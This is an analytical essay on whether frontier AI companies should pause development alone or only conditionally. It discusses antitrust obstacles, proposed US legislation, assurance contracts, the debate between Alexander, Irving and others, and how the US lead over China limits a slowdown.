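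Some opponents doubt the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and set out a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides leadership. The lawyer Evan Miller also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, and he describes several existing routes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

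ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI didn't need legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, which weakens the case for waiting. He is right about most safety work, because it needs no agreement with a rival. His position is less convincing for a shared limit on training, where the legal danger Felstead describes is real. A company that cites antitrust law to explain why it hasn't signed a joint limit may well be sincere, but outsiders should be suspicious if it cites the same law to explain why it hasn't given an evaluator access.

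### The threat of a stricter law

Companies may also keep a pledge because they fear the law that a scandal would bring, as the molecular biologists did in the 1970s. By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. (A House bill that Representative Lori Trahan backed in June would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, ArcaMax reported.)

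The proposals differ in how much restraint they would make compulsory. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but would do less about models used only internally. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside the companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, restraint would depend largely on companies' voluntary pledges until September 2028.

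A threatened law deters breaches most when its passage is uncertain. Suppose a strict law would cost a company $10 billion, and news of a broken pledge would make the law 20 percentage points more likely to pass. A breach that became public would then have an expected cost of $2 billion. If the law already has a 95 per cent chance of passing, a scandal can add at most 5 points, or $500 million. If Congress clearly won't act, the scandal adds nothing. The cost also depends on what the company thinks of the law. Amodei has asked for legislation, so a bill like the one he wants would hardly threaten Anthropic, but a complete ban on recursive self-improvement would.

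The threat of legislation makes new pledges harder to interpret. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. Anthropic announced its delays that month, and the signatories of the White House accord, which has no penalties, set their first deadlines for just before and after the new Congress takes office. A company trying to shape or soften the coming law would have chosen much the same dates as one worried about its models.

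The prospect of a law can lead more companies to pledge while making each pledge weaker evidence of sincerity. Suppose that when no law is in prospect, sincere companies make a certain pledge with probability 0.5 and opportunists with probability 0.1. An outsider who initially thought a company had a 0.3 probability of being sincere would raise that to 0.68 on hearing the pledge. If a looming law raises the probabilities of pledging to 0.8 and 0.6, the outsider would raise the estimate only to 0.36.

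These pledges still have some value because fear can make a company act. But the fear can pass, and Short and Toffel found that promises made under threat are less reliable. If the federal bills stall in 2027, outsiders will learn more from seeing which companies keep their waiting periods and evaluators than they did from the announcements.

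## Should a company pause alone or only if others do?

A company that wants to slow down before Congress acts can stop regardless of what its rivals do, or it can pledge to stop only if they do too. The conditional pledge avoids giving the company's lead to rivals who keep racing. But every company could make such a pledge and keep racing while waiting for another to stop first. In November 2026, people who agreed that the race was dangerous disagreed about which option a company should choose.

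### What a conditional pledge has to specify

A company that says "we will pause if our competitors do" can keep training for years without breaking its word. A rival of OpenAI and Google could make a more useful pledge, such as this hypothetical one: "If OpenAI and Google both stop all training runs above 10²⁷ operations by 1 June 2027, we will stop ours within 14 days. An auditor accepted by all three companies will decide whether they have stopped. We will stay paused for as long as they do, up to six months."

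If a company pledges to pause only if certain rivals do, any strong rival it leaves out can take the lead during the pause. But with each rival it adds, one more company can prevent the pause by refusing to join. A pledge that applies only if every AI developer in the world stops will probably never take effect, so a company that doesn't intend to pause can safely make it. A pledge is better evidence of sincerity if rivals could realistically meet its condition.

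The pledge also has to define a pause in a way that fits companies that work differently. A rival might stop its largest training runs but keep improving an existing model through reinforcement learning, or keep running small experiments that make the next large run more efficient.

If a company decides whether its rivals have paused, it can always conclude that the evidence is insufficient. Anthropic's current conditional pledges have this weakness because they depend on how the company interprets the evidence about its competitors.

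An offer to pause if rivals do needs a deadline, or rivals can put off answering indefinitely. The pause also needs rules for when it ends. Reports of a breach may be false, so the auditor should have a short period to check them, though a company that really was cheating would gain that time over its rivals.

### Four companies waiting for one another

Four companies might all want a joint pause but differ in how many others must pause first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used such thresholds in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots and a nearly identical one doesn't.

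| Company | Others that must pause first, case 1 | Others that must pause first, case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

In case 1, company A pauses without waiting for anyone. B joins after seeing one company pause, C after seeing two, and D after seeing three. In case 2, A and B each wait to see one other company pause first, so neither does, and C and D don't either. An outsider might conclude that the four companies racing in case 2 cared much less about safety than the four that paused in case 1, but the only difference is that A waited for one other company to pause first.

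An assurance contract can solve case 2. It binds nobody until enough parties have signed, much as a crowdfunding site charges backers only if a project reaches its target. Here, that means all four companies. A can safely sign first, because its signature commits it to nothing until the others sign. If the first three have signed, D knows that its signature will make all four pause, which meets even D's demanding condition. If D refuses, the others won't pause, so refusing doesn't let D race while they hold back.

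The all-four rule is weak because a single refusal blocks the pause. If each company independently has a 90 per cent chance of signing, the chance that all four sign is 66 per cent. With ten companies, it is 35 per cent. But in case 2, not all four need to sign the contract. If only A and B signed, each would have the one partner it wanted, and C and D would then follow, provided they had been honest about their thresholds.

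An assurance contract gets a pause started but doesn't stop a company from cheating later. Preventing that depends on how quickly the others would notice and respond. A signed agreement between American competitors to limit training would also face the antitrust problem that Felstead describes.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Scott Alexander supports a pause that binds everyone. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause, even though the supporter repeatedly explains that the proposal is for a mutual one.

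Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA* set off the debate of November 2026. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Under Alexander's definition, quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), companies worried about AI safety must stop regardless of what their rivals do, worried employees must resign even from safety jobs, and worried countries must restrict AI even if others keep racing. Alexander objects that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

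He divides the alternatives into two. Plan A is a global pause. The label comes from *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Plan C is what to do without a global pause. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarizes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026): the safety-minded companies race to widen their lead, then pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up.

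Alexander would much prefer Plan A but thinks it will probably fail, so he wants to protect the world's chances under Plan C. He argues that if the most careful companies stop alone, or their most careful employees resign, less careful people will build the decisive AI. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply to Buterin in which Alexander says his second choice is a pause that the most safety-minded companies "work out" among themselves. He accepts that they may fail to agree, but denies that the better side should then surrender.

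Mowshowitz concedes that much of the hope may lie in Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He doubts that calls to stop hurt Plan C much. He thinks extreme calls might, but he expects reasonable ones to help even Plan C on balance.

Plan C also depends on the careful companies having a lead they can use up. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month. If that is right, Anthropic's researchers would have a few weeks to solve a problem that remains unsolved after years of work, though they would have very capable AI to help.

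### A pause that ends if nobody follows

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, defends a less drastic way of going first. One frontier company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, but keep its staff and move them to alignment and product work. If this didn't lead others to pause, the company would resume training.

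In case 2 above, a temporary pause could be enough. Suppose each company needs three weeks to confirm that another has paused and to respond. A announces a six-week pause. B joins at week three, so A has the one partner it wanted and can stay paused. C joins at week six and D at week nine. If confirming and responding took seven weeks, A would resume training before anyone joined. A temporary pause therefore has to last longer than rivals need to confirm it and respond.

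Irving also disputes that a conditional pledge is always easier to get from a company than a unilateral pause. A company pausing alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, then adapt the definition as others join. A conditional pledge requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which Irving says is "not the kind of evidence companies tend to act on". For instance, if Google said that it had "slowed some training", executives at other companies would have to decide whether to halt projects worth billions of dollars based on that phrase.

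He is right about the difficulty of starting, but the same ambiguity returns when the company has to decide whether anyone has followed. The company could limit the damage by promising to pause for eight weeks and to extend the pause only if an auditor confirmed that a named rival had stopped too. If the evidence were unclear, the company would still have paused for eight weeks, whereas under a conditional pledge it would never have paused at all.

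A first move should also be large enough for rivals to take seriously. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because its other research continues. Lifland thinks this slightly understates the effect, but a rival that accepted the estimate would still have little reason to make a sacrifice in return. Irving's broader version would also stop small-scale capability research, a larger sacrifice that would give rivals stronger evidence of the company's commitment.

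### Does a pause put worse companies in the lead?

The main objection to pausing alone is that the least careful companies would then set the pace of AI development. Anthropic gave this objection when it dropped its promise to pause. Decker (2026) makes an economic version of it in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize. Decker argues that monitoring a model closely, or delaying it when something looks wrong, takes money and time, so companies can do it only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the others would catch up and, in Decker's view, everyone would take more risks.

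The length of the lead limits what a lone pause can achieve. If the leader is two months ahead of a less careful rival and pauses for six, the frontier stands still for about two months. The rival then passes the leader and is four months ahead when the leader resumes.

Whether a company should pause alone depends on how much more dangerous its rival is and how likely others are to follow. In an invented example, the leader's AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing disaster if the leader carries on, and the rival's has a 40 per cent chance if the leader pauses alone. A joint pause would cut the risk to 10 per cent.

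| Leader's choice | Risk if others follow | Risk if nobody follows | How likely others must be to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for good | 10% | 40% | More than 67% |
| Stop briefly, then resume | 10% | 22% | More than 17% |

The last column gives the probability that the others follow above which stopping is safer than carrying on. For a permanent stop, if that probability is *p*, the risk is 10*p* + 40(1 − *p*) per cent, which is below the 20 per cent risk of carrying on only when *p* is above two thirds. The threshold is much lower for Irving's version because, if the others don't follow, the leader carries on after losing only some of its lead, which raises the risk to 22 per cent.

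These figures assume that careful companies are much safer than careless ones. Someone more pessimistic might put the risk at 90 per cent if the leader carries on, 92 per cent if it stops for good and nobody follows, and 50 per cent after a joint pause. A permanent stop then lowers the overall risk if there is more than about a 5 per cent chance that the others will follow. The case for staying in the race depends on the careful company being able to build the technology much more safely than anyone else, which explains much of the disagreement about stopping alone.

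### How far the lead over China limits a slowdown

According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argues in his September essay that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If the companies slow down more, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei fears that the projects would neglect the risks of losing control of AI, and that even if they avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily. He had earlier told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down.

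Competition with China affects how long all the leading American companies can pause together much more than whether one of them should pause alone. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of their Chinese competitors, and the American lead would barely change. A company that cites China as its reason for not stopping alone needs to explain why its American rivals couldn't keep the lead without it.

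The size of the US lead over China matters a great deal for a joint pause, and estimates put it in months. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the gap. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) might leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American lead in AI research at a few months.

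Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day waiting period Amodei wants the law to require would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If the lead is only a few months, a delay of that length could use up most of it. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are median estimates with a wide spread.

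Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the lead allows, and so would probably need an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. His plan is close to Irving's, except that a country would carry it out rather than a company. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he also favours negotiating with China on safety, and he welcomed the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House set up with China in September.

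Counting the months between today's models may give the wrong limit for a pause. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the relevant gap is the one that would exist if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers rely on their own chips, researchers and data, but also on smuggled chips, distillation and other help from American technology. If half of their speed came from American sources and the United States could cut those off, they would need 12 months to close a six-month gap with a leader that had stopped. Distillation also helps a follower catch up more than overtake, because a follower can't distill a better model that nobody has built.

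Parrack thinks the United States can risk slowing its research because its main advantage is computing power, of which it has about nine times as much as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if the two had equally capable AI. It could then gain 0.9 months on its rival for every month of work. If a pause erased a three-month lead, the company could rebuild it in a little over three months.

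The recovery would come too late if a few months in second place were enough to lose permanently. Parrack also considers whether China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, and whether export controls might fail. But although a slowdown could shrink the lead, it could also protect it by giving companies time to secure their models against spies, who could otherwise copy a model overnight and erase most of a lead of several months.

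Stefan Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country with a better model still needs factories to build drones, and China could be ahead in manufacturing while the United States is ahead in software. Bauschard also warns that trying to win by a large margin is risky, because China's leaders might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American companies if they believed those companies were about to gain a lasting advantage.

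### Which of these disagreements could evidence settle?

Several of these disagreements are about facts, such as how fast Chinese developers would catch up with a halted American industry and how much safer the most careful company's AI is than its rivals'. Amodei thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, while Lifland doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. Better measurements and more alignment research should bring some of these estimates closer together, though perhaps not before companies have to decide whether to pause.

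Alexander and Mowshowitz would both welcome a global pause, and their disagreement over calls to stop is mostly about strategy. They differ over whether urging careful people to leave the race makes a pause more likely, and how much it weakens the fallback if no pause happens. The answers depend on how rivals, politicians and the public would react, which is hard to learn without trying it. Irving and Alexander also disagree about strategy, in their case over conditional pledges. A company could settle part of that dispute without giving up much by announcing a short pause with clear terms and seeing whether anyone joined.

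Other objections would remain even if everyone agreed on all of this. Häggström holds that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid it. He compares the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop the car, but Amodei's first essay seemed to him to propose slowing to 50, and the second only to 85.

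Häggström's principle is partly about results, and that part faces the objection about careless rivals, since a company that stops may delay disaster by at most the length of its lead. But the principle can also mean that some acts are wrong even if others will do them anyway. A company that accepted this would refuse to build a machine with a 20 per cent chance of causing disaster, even if it expected a worse company to build one with a 40 per cent chance. Someone who cares only about the total risk would tell it to build the machine.

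Buterin objects to Plan C because he thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted the same way. "We are the good guys, so we must get there first" fails this test because every competitor can believe it. A well-designed conditional pledge passes because, if every leading company made one and someone moved first, they would all stop.

Alexander answers the moral charge by saying that he thinks war is evil but wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender, and that he would like every country to give up nuclear weapons but wouldn't ask one to disarm while its enemies kept theirs. Pace replies with a hypothetical in which firing more than 100 nuclear weapons kills everyone, whoever fires them. One country is secretly building enough to threaten the world, and another starts doing the same to get there first. Pace asks whether the second country deserves a reward or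 a punishment. Alexander's comparisons work best if a careful company's AI is mainly a defence against a careless company's, but Pace's hypothetical fits better if the careful company's AI could itself cause the disaster.
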